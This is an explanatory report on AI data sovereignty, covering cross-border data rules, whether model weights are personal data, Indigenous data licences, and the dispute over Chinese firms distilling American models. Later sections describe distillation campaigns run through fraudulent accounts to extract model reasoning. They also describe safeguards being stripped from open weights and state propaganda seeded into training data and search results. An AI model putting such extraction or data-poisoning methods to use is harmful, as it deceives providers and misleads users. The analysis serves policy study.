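The most detailed of these rules is the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). Since April 2025 it has limited deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. It also limits such deals with companies based in those countries or at least half owned by owners there, and with most people who live there. The limits apply once the data covers more than a certain number of Americans within 12 months.

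| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological profiles, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest threshold applies. For example, 5,000 medical records fall below the threshold on their own, but adding location data from the patients' phones lowers it to 1,000. The thresholds apply even if the data is anonymised or encrypted.

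Above the threshold, an American company may not sell or license the data to a Chinese one. It may hire a Chinese contractor or accept a Chinese investor only if it follows set security requirements, and it may do neither if the data is genomic. It may sell to a European company if the contract forbids resale to the listed countries.

Whether training abroad breaks the rule therefore depends on who gets access, not on where the computers are. An American laboratory that rents computing from a Chinese-owned company in Frankfurt would need to meet the security requirements. In one of the rule's examples, an American institution can do medical research in its own laboratory in a listed country if it sends American staff and gives nobody else access.

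In another example, from the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, the American subsidiary of a company from a listed country trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. This is illegal if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the records. A model that has learned to diagnose illness from the same records but cannot reproduce them seems to be allowed, so the parent could still benefit from the data.

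The ban on sales also doesn't cover data that the recipient collects directly from the people it describes. For example, the ban apparently doesn't apply when someone in Ohio types a medical history into a Chinese chatbot.

### Exporting data from China and Europe

China's rules depend on how much data leaves and how sensitive it is. Under provisions from March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it exports personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. For smaller exports, it can usually sign the government's standard contract with the foreign recipient and file a copy, or obtain a certificate. It needs none of these for non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people. It always needs the assessment to export "important data", a category that the authorities define sector by sector.

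These rules do not define the status of model weights. The export controls on AI technology that China proposed in October 2026 would cover some models more directly. Chinese regulators also seem interested in what their own developers send to foreign AI companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports an investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic.

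The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows personal data to go to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For other countries, the sender normally needs standard contract clauses and has to check that local law won't undermine them. A French hospital that sends patient records to a laboratory abroad to train a model therefore needs a legal basis for the transfer as well as for the training.

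Letting people abroad access data remotely can also count as transferring it. The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, largely because staff in China could access European users' data. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers, but was reconsidering that ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

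The GDPR does not protect industrial data that doesn't identify anyone, such as a furnace's temperature log. The European Commission's Data Union Strategy of November 2025 promised measures to stop sensitive data of this kind from leaking abroad, and guidelines for judging whether other countries treat European data fairly. It also aims to give European developers more training data through shared "data spaces" and "data labs". The strategy is a plan rather than a law, so it does not regulate sending a furnace log abroad to train a model.

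### Trade agreements that forbid localisation

A country that wants to keep its data at home may have already signed a trade agreement that limits its power to require this. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids its members to make companies use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Vietnam, New Zealand and Britain, has a similar ban, with an exception for legitimate public policy aims.

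Both agreements exclude public procurement and government-held information. A national archive can therefore keep its recordings in the country, but a law requiring private hospitals or factories to keep their data there would be easier to challenge. Neither agreement mentions model weights, and a company could argue that exporting them is an ordinary electronic transfer.

The United States has been inconsistent about rules that keep data from leaving a country. In 2023 it withdrew its support for rules on free data flows at the World Trade Organization, and its Justice Department now restricts some data flows. But in a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate, which makes it easier for companies to send Indonesians' data to the United States.

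### Are the weights personal data?

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set a test for whether a model is anonymous. A model passes only if the chance of extracting personal data from its weights or obtaining it through questions is insignificant, given the methods people are reasonably likely to use. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that language models do not store personal data, because they break text into tokens and learn how the tokens relate. That argument is hard to maintain for a model that reproduces whole passages, as the Munich court found OpenAI's models did with song lyrics.

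The board did not put a number on "insignificant". Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of 10 million patients, and an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting any particular record. The attacker could still expect to extract about ten.

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people behind it, but not necessarily for one that can't. By the same reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for the hospital that trained the model but not for a stranger who downloads them. The European Commission has since proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR.

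From 2029, the EU's health-data law will let developers apply to train medical AI models on patient records inside secure computing environments. Developers will be able to take out only non-personal data, so if a model's weights count as personal data, the model will have to stay inside.

South Korea's privacy regulator fined the payment app Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won ($4.2 million) for sending customer data to the Chinese-owned company Alipay, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model it had built with the data (PIPC, 2025). The model gave Apple a score predicting whether a customer had enough money to pay. Kakao Pay first sent data on about 16 million users in 2018, and later sent daily updates that covered some 40 million people, including Android users, who had no need for an Apple score.

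The regulator had to show only that Alipay had built the model from unlawfully transferred data, not that anyone could extract a customer's details from it. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay in June 2026. The judges held that customers who had agreed to identity checks and billing had not agreed to the transfer. The court did not rule on the order against Alipay.

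IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* notes that American regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models, while European regulators have concentrated on the underlying data. Deletion is a strong deterrent for a scoring model with one known owner. It would be much harder to justify for a large language model if only a tiny share of the training data was unlawful, and it cannot work once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

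### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, its privacy policy stated that the company stored users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority asked the company for details on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

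Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that Italians could still use DeepSeek's website. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It listed several breaches, including an unclear legal basis, a privacy policy only in English and no representative in the EU.

The order treats storage in China as a failure of security, not as an unlawful transfer. In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) explain that when users type directly into a service based in China, no European organisation is exporting their data, so the GDPR's chapter on transfers may not apply. They suggest that some other regulators confused this direct collection with a transfer. The rest of the GDPR still applies because DeepSeek offered its service to people in the EU.

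South Korea's regulator took a more cooperative approach, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February. Asiae's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reports that an inspection found the app had sent users' prompts to a cloud platform owned by ByteDance and that users could not refuse to have their prompts used for training. The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had passed on, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and appoint a representative in South Korea.

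Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension. By then, DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy and let users opt out of training, but the regulator had not yet verified the deletion, according to Asiae's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists another finding in November 2025 that covered the corrections.

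DeepSeek still sends Korean users' data to China, but it now notifies users and lets them refuse. The regulator never objected to foreign storage itself. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), one of the regulator's officials said that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to tell users or get their permission.

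The Italian ban was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea than in Italy partly because the South Korean regulator has a record of tough enforcement. In both countries, people can still download DeepSeek's open weights and run them without sending data to China.

Worldwide downloads of DeepSeek rose 960 per cent in the nine months after the release of its R1 model. Its market share is 43 per cent in Russia and between 11 and 18 per cent in parts of Africa, but low in the West. Christakis and Raj give regulators much of the credit for the low Western share, though many people there already used ChatGPT. An Italian who switches to ChatGPT still sends prompts to a foreign company, and Christakis and Raj point out that keeping DeepSeek out may deepen Europe's dependence on American companies.

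### Kenya's health records

Campaigners in Kenya went to court to stop their government from giving the United States access to Kenyans' medical records. The two countries had signed a $2.45 billion health agreement in December 2025 to pay for work on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, with $1.6 billion coming from the United States. A linked agreement would give the American government access to the records. The deal was about health care rather than AI, but once a foreign government holds such records, only the contract and that government's own laws stop it from training a model on them.

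The High Court suspended the deal within weeks, and the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026. The appeal judges reasoned that patients could die if treatment stopped, and that no court had yet found the deal unconstitutional, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court struck down both agreements on 8 December 2026 and refused the government's request for a 30-day delay, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Court nullifies US$2.5b ‘America First’ health deal* (2026). She ruled against the agreements mainly because the government had not properly consulted the public. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) reports that she held that ministers cannot commit Kenyans to a binding agreement without meaningful public participation. The court also found the safeguards for medical information inadequate, according to allAfrica's *Kenya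 to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026).

Kenya's health minister said the government would comply with the ruling and appeal it, and promised that treatment would continue. A new agreement might survive in court if the government consulted the public and protected the records better. But the judgment cannot bring back any records that may have gone abroad while the deal was in force.

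The case also shows how little bargaining power some countries have. Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda signed similar agreements, while other governments resisted them over access to health data and biological samples, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026). The United States restricts deals that would give China the health records of more than 10,000 Americans, yet it made access to a whole country's health records part of an aid package.

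### What localisation costs, and whether it helps security

Most estimates of the cost of data localisation come from economic models. The OECD and the World Trade Organization calculated in 2025 that world output would fall by about 4.5 per cent if every country completely closed its borders to data, though nobody is proposing this. A 2015 study by Leviathan Security Group, a consultancy, instead compared cloud prices and found that companies confined to local servers would pay 30 to 60 per cent more in some countries.

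Those prices are old. A more basic problem is that if a country with few GPUs bans the export of medical records, there may be nobody who can train a large model on them. Privacy rules can also have drawbacks without localisation. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research linking them to slower releases of language models in Europe.

The evidence that localisation improves security is weak. Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, two American privacy scholars, assessed localisation against a widely used international security standard and concluded that it would disrupt 13 of the standard's 14 groups of controls. For instance, a company that cannot combine its records from different countries may miss an attack that affects all those countries. Their conclusion is based on how companies work rather than on a count of breaches.

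A week before the Russian invasion of February 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed a law that had required government data to stay in the country. Ministries then moved data to foreign clouds, and a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war, according to Microsoft, one of the cloud suppliers. In South Korea, a fire at a government data centre in September 2025 destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no off-site backup. A backup elsewhere in South Korea would have saved those files, so only the Ukrainian case supports storing copies abroad.

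Localisation makes enforcement easier. A regulator can inspect a server in its own country and fine the company that runs it, whereas Italy could do little to DeepSeek beyond issuing an order. The most useful rule for training data would probably control who can read the records and what models they can take away. It can allow encrypted backups abroad.

### Māori speech and the CARE principles

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has tried to keep control of its recordings of te reo, the Māori language. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud, and more than 2,500 of them recorded about 310 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system, which it says transcribes te reo with 92 per cent accuracy. When the American company Lionbridge offered about $45 an hour for Māori speech, Te Hiku urged people to refuse.

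Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence for its data and software. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and the licence treats Te Hiku as the caretaker of the recordings rather than their owner. Anyone who wants to use them must get permission, respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori. For example, a company could not use the recordings for a paid language app without an agreement.

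The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, express similar ideas in a general form. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-labelled archive of Māori songs that anyone can download would satisfy FAIR, but to follow CARE, its managers would also have to ask who benefits from the downloads and whether Māori can refuse them. The CARE principles carry no penalties, so they bind only institutions that adopt them.

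Trade law can obstruct such claims. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the New Zealand government, examined the rules on data flows in the CPTPP, a trade agreement. It found that the rules put Māori interests at significant risk and that the agreement's exceptions did not protect Māori well enough.

### African licences with two sets of terms

Most open licences treat a student in Lagos and a company in California alike. Two newer African licences do not.

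| Licence | Who wrote it | Local users | Foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOODL | Legal researchers led from the University of Pretoria | Free use in Africa and other developing countries, with conditions such as giving credit | Must share benefits with the community, in money or in other ways |
| Esethu | Lelapa AI, a South African company, and colleagues | Free use for African organisations | Must pay for commercial use, which funds more data collection |

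NOODL stands for Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from an Igbo phrase about building up the community. The first dataset under the Esethu licence is recorded isiXhosa speech.

No community is known to have enforced NOODL, Esethu or the Kaitiakitanga Licence in court, and enforcement would be difficult. The owner would first have to discover that a developer had used the recordings, and developers rarely publish full lists of their training data. The developer might also have trained its model in Singapore, where a contract cannot override the copyright exception for data analysis. A foreign company could buy a finished model from an African start-up that had used the data for free, so the licence would have to cover models as well as recordings.

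Te Hiku keeps the recordings on its own machines and approves each user, which is safer than publishing the recordings with conditions. It also takes more work, and someone in the community has to have the authority to decide who can use them.

### Do the conditions leave small languages out?

The main objection to these licences is that developers will avoid the data, and speakers will end up with worse models. This worry is reasonable, because a leading developer can easily do without a few hundred hours of isiXhosa, and its lawyers may prefer to skip any dataset with unusual terms. The conditions also fit badly with open-weight models, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot control whether users are in Lagos or California. The data could therefore be hardest to use for fully open projects like Apertus, which place special emphasis on including small languages.

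OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, is some evidence against the objection. It supports Māori, and OpenAI lists about 1,400 hours of Māori audio from the web in its training data. Te Hiku criticised the company for using the language without Māori consent. Whisper does not support Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, although volunteers had already given more than 2,000 hours of it to Mozilla's Common Voice project for anyone to use without conditions. The audio developers could scrape from the web seems to have mattered more than the audio communities had licensed.

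One model from 2022 is too little evidence to settle the question, and developers may become more interested in licensed recordings as they run out of fresh web data. That would give communities more bargaining power. A community could publish a small test set, so that any developer can measure how well its model understands the language, and keep the rest to negotiate with. In return for the full recordings, it could ask for a speech tool that its members can afford, much as Iceland traded data for access to OpenAI's models.

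## Is training on another country's model a theft of its data?

Under existing law, training a model on another model's answers looks more like a breach of contract than a theft. A rival can copy some of what an American company's model can do without obtaining its weights or training data, because the company sells the model's answers to anyone with an account. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of collecting those answers on an industrial scale to train rival models. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but there is much less support for the claim that it explains China's progress.

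### How a student model learns from a teacher

Developers call this kind of training distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, introduced the modern version in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. They used the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

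loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to answer i, and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. For a photo of a husky, a teacher might put 80 per cent on "dog", 19 per cent on "wolf" and almost nothing on "lorry". The student learns from this that huskies resemble wolves, which the bare label "dog" would not have taught it.

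A customer of Claude or ChatGPT usually sees only the text of an answer, not the probabilities behind it. The student's developer therefore collects questions and answers and fine-tunes the student on them, much as it would on answers written by human experts. In the formula, p is then 1 for each token the teacher produced and 0 for every other token, so each answer carries less information and the developer needs more of them. A teacher can also generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts.

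Companies distil their own models because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Helen Toner, who runs the Georgetown research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones. Academics also distil commercial models, and most people in the field accept this as long as the result doesn't compete with the original.

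Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. The student learns only from the teacher's answers to the questions it was asked, and it may be too small to do everything the teacher does. It also needs its own pretraining. Anthropic has reported 16 million suspicious exchanges with Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text that Apertus trained on. To get the whole model, a thief would need the weights file, which Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading model.

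But 32 billion tokens would be a very large dataset for fine-tuning. It would let a developer skip some of the most expensive work at that stage, which is finding good problems and solutions.

### What the American companies reported

In a letter to Congress on 12 February 2026, quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models". OpenAI had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Toner told senators that Google had also reported attempts by Chinese companies to distil its models.

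The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent.

Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted examples of coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its models to avoid those subjects.

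Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This would be odd for engineers who were only using Claude to write software, though they might have wanted to try the new version.

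Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records. The company also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these developers and cites the campaigns as a reason for strict chip controls. OpenAI and Google have made similar reports, but they have the same commercial interest, so their support is only partly independent.

The number of exchanges Anthropic reports has grown since then. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over six weeks. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). Some of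 this growth may come from better detection rather than more distillation.

### A government advisory and 300 Chinese documents

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI companies in a joint advisory. The table compares Anthropic's February count with the advisory's claims, as given in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

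| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the US agencies say it took |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Output from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Step-by-step reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Not in the February account | Output from Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 |
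| StepFun | Not in the February account | Reasoning and coding skills, in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not in the February account | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, by mid-2026 |

The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure left out data that DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. That data probably cost DeepSeek little. At $15 per million tokens, for example, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000. The more important omission is the cost of developing the teacher model.

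They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them.

The White House has made at least one accusation with less support. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Johnson notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Because of the June cut-off, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than four weeks in total by then. Pretraining a large model usually takes months, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

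Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found evidence that doesn't depend on American companies or agencies (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 to make training material in languages other than Chinese.

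These researchers published their methods, so there is little doubt about what they did, and it is hard to call their work covert theft. The documents show that distillation of American models is common in China, but they show less about how much it contributed to the best Chinese models. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, without telling companies to use American models as teachers.

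### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The three US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation.

Toner disagrees. She told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. They also have good engineers and their own ideas, and they can get American secrets in other ways, including hacking and recruiting. Two people familiar with Chinese developers also pointed to engineering, algorithms and data when they spoke to Reuters, while a US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason.

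Chinese officials and academics reject the whole accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. American officials had already raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

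Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the Chinese case at length. It points out that American academics also distilled OpenAI's models to make Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna. Its best argument is that DeepSeek designed new ways for a model to handle long texts using less memory and computation, and that a chatbot's answers do not reveal how to do this.

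Fudan's argument that Americans also distill Chinese models is much weaker. Its example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind Cursor. But Cursor built Composer 2 on the weights of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had published for others to use. Alpaca is a fairer comparison, although it was a research project rather than a commercial rival.

According to The News International, DeepSeek's own researchers thought in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to those models. By that estimate, distillation would save them three to six months, which is a long time in this industry. Even nine months behind, though, DeepSeek would be closer to the best American models than almost any other company outside the United States and China. The estimate is secondhand, and it may understate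 the past benefit of distillation, because DeepSeek would keep the answers it had already collected. Still, it fits Toner's view better than the agencies'.

Anthropic also argues that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since examples of good code do not teach a student model when to refuse. But the result depends on what the student's developer does next. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for example, resisted misuse better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in tests by Choi and colleagues. The more lasting problem is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whether or not the model learned from Claude.

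### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A company that opens accounts under false names and trains a rival on the answers therefore breaks its contract. But a contract is hard to enforce across a border. Anthropic can close the accounts, or sue in the United States and then try to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer publishes a dataset of Claude's answers, a developer that downloads it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

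Copyright law would apply to that developer too, but the answers probably aren't copyrighted. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2025 that an American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office says that writing a prompt doesn't usually make someone the author of the result. OpenAI's terms also give the customer whatever rights the company has in an answer. Chinese courts have been more generous to users, and in 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in an image he had generated with Stable Diffusion. That doesn't help OpenAI either, because the user in a distillation case is the distiller, who would get any such copyright.

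Trade-secret law may be the companies' best chance. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Ordinary answers hardly qualify, because the company sells them to millions of people. The hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering is a better candidate, and Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data could also count. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company may reverse-engineer a secret but may not get it by misrepresentation. A court might have to decide whether using a false account turns lawful reverse engineering into theft. The Next Web and Fudan both note that the law remains unsettled.

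Critics find the companies' complaint hypocritical, because OpenAI and Anthropic trained on vast amounts of other people's writing and code, mostly without asking or paying. The judge in a case against Anthropic held that a company may train a model on a lawfully bought novel without the author's permission. If so, it is hard to see why training on a chatbot's answers should be theft, particularly as the novel is copyrighted and the answers probably aren't. The companies have a better complaint about the false accounts, which would be deceptive however the distiller used the answers.

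Data sovereignty doesn't give the United States much of a claim either, because Claude's answers draw on text from all over the world, some of it Chinese. America's stake in them comes from the money and engineering its companies put into the model, and protecting that investment is ordinary industrial policy. China also has a concern about its own data, because its developers may have sent Chinese data to Anthropic in their questions.

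### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios sent government departments a memorandum on what he called adversarial distillation. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American AI companies, help them develop defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign companies accountable. The memorandum named no company and imposed no penalty. Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, and that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage that Asia Times quoted. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

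Congress is considering a more forceful measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the act would work.

1. Within 180 days, the government would identify companies from countries of concern that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the firms that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
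2. It would publish their names in a list of attackers.
3. Officials would vote on adding each one to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.
4. The president could freeze their American property, but would not have to.

Just Security defends the president's discretion over sanctions because a company might stop distilling to avoid them. This works only if the company thinks the president would impose them. In June a panel of officials had already approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). DeepSeek could reasonably conclude that the threat was not very serious.

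Critics cited in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) also say the bill would rely too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. A company can change those terms whenever it likes, so it could partly decide who faced sanctions. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which is a better test because it would exclude a student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers under a real name. Sanctions could also hurt American companies, particularly those like Cursor that have built products on Chinese weights.

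Little of this had become law by the end of 2026. Congress had still not passed the Model Theft Act in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to. Supporters had hoped to attach the act to the annual defence bill. In October, members of both parties proposed a separate bill for federal guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). By mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI was already on the list for other reasons.

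Most of the practical response has come from the AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected campaigns through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers limit what they share because they fear breaking competition law. Toner and Just Security both argue that the government should state clearly what competitors may tell one another. In October, Anthropic restricted how customers can edit the history of a conversation with Claude, which makes its reasoning harder to extract.

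The September advisory recommends a more troubling defence, which is to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that some of those suspects will be ordinary customers. A foreign hospital that sends thousands of similar records to an American model might look like a distiller. It could complain if its account were blocked, but it would have no way of knowing that its answers had got worse.

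### Are the countermeasures slowing Chinese releases?

Chinese developers lost some of their access to answers from American models at about the same time as they lost access to American chips abroad, so the effects of the two losses are easy to confuse. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) and The News International report four of these effects.

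| Company | Reported effect | Reported cause | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Partly the safeguards against distillation | Yes |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | The November rule on remote computing | Not yet |
| Moonshot | Time between major releases may double to a year or more | Complete loss of computing abroad | Not yet |
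| DeepSeek | Lag may grow to nine months | Complete loss of distillation | Not yet |

Only the first is a delay that has already happened and that anyone attributes to the safeguards. The only source, an unnamed person, called them part of the cause. The timing supports this a little, because the computing rule took effect only on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished. Z.AI also had a lot to lose from the safeguards, since US agencies say it took billions of tokens from American models as recently as this year. But GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion weights, and models of that size can be late for many reasons.

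In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which the company says matches models three or four times larger. If that is even roughly true, the safeguards have somewhat delayed Z.AI's largest model, but the company can still compete.

Moonshot's expected delay comes from chips. The company also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia processors in Indonesia. No one has published a similar estimate of how far the safeguards alone have set Moonshot back, although Anthropic counted more than 3 million exchanges from the company.

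Restrictions on chips and on distillation also strengthen each other. A developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects, as Anthropic points out, so chip limits make distillation less useful. Distillation also reduces the number of chips a developer needs, because it doesn't have to run thousands of experiments to produce good examples itself. Losing both could therefore delay a company more than the separate estimates suggest.

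The safeguards also affect countries outside the dispute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would bar a Korean or Swiss developer from training a competing national model on their models' answers without permission. A project that wants good examples in Thai or Amharic can instead generate them with an open-weight model whose licence allows this, such as many of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba can no longer train Qwen on American models' answers and Qwen improves more slowly, AI Singapore and others that build on Qwen will wait longer for a better base model.

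## Can one state influence another's models through public text?

A state can influence foreign models by publishing text that anyone may copy, though the effects found so far are uneven. When a government controls its country's press, American chatbots describe it more favourably in that country's language than in English, probably in part because they were trained on state media. Pro-Russian websites have also got false claims into chatbots' answers, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets don't cover. Unlike a newspaper suing OpenAI, these governments gain when developers take their text for free.

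### Training and web search

Developers pick up text produced by states when they crawl the web for training data, and many months can pass between the crawl and the model's release. A developer that later discovers propaganda in the data cannot simply delete it from the weights, but it can fine-tune the model to answer differently or filter the data for the next model. Anyone who has already downloaded open weights still has the old version.

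A chatbot can also find the text while answering a question. It sends a query to a search engine, copies passages from the results into its context window and bases its answer on them. The model's weights do not change, so a page that a propagandist publishes in the morning can affect an answer the same afternoon. The developer can stop this just as quickly by blocking the site.

### Chinese state media in training data

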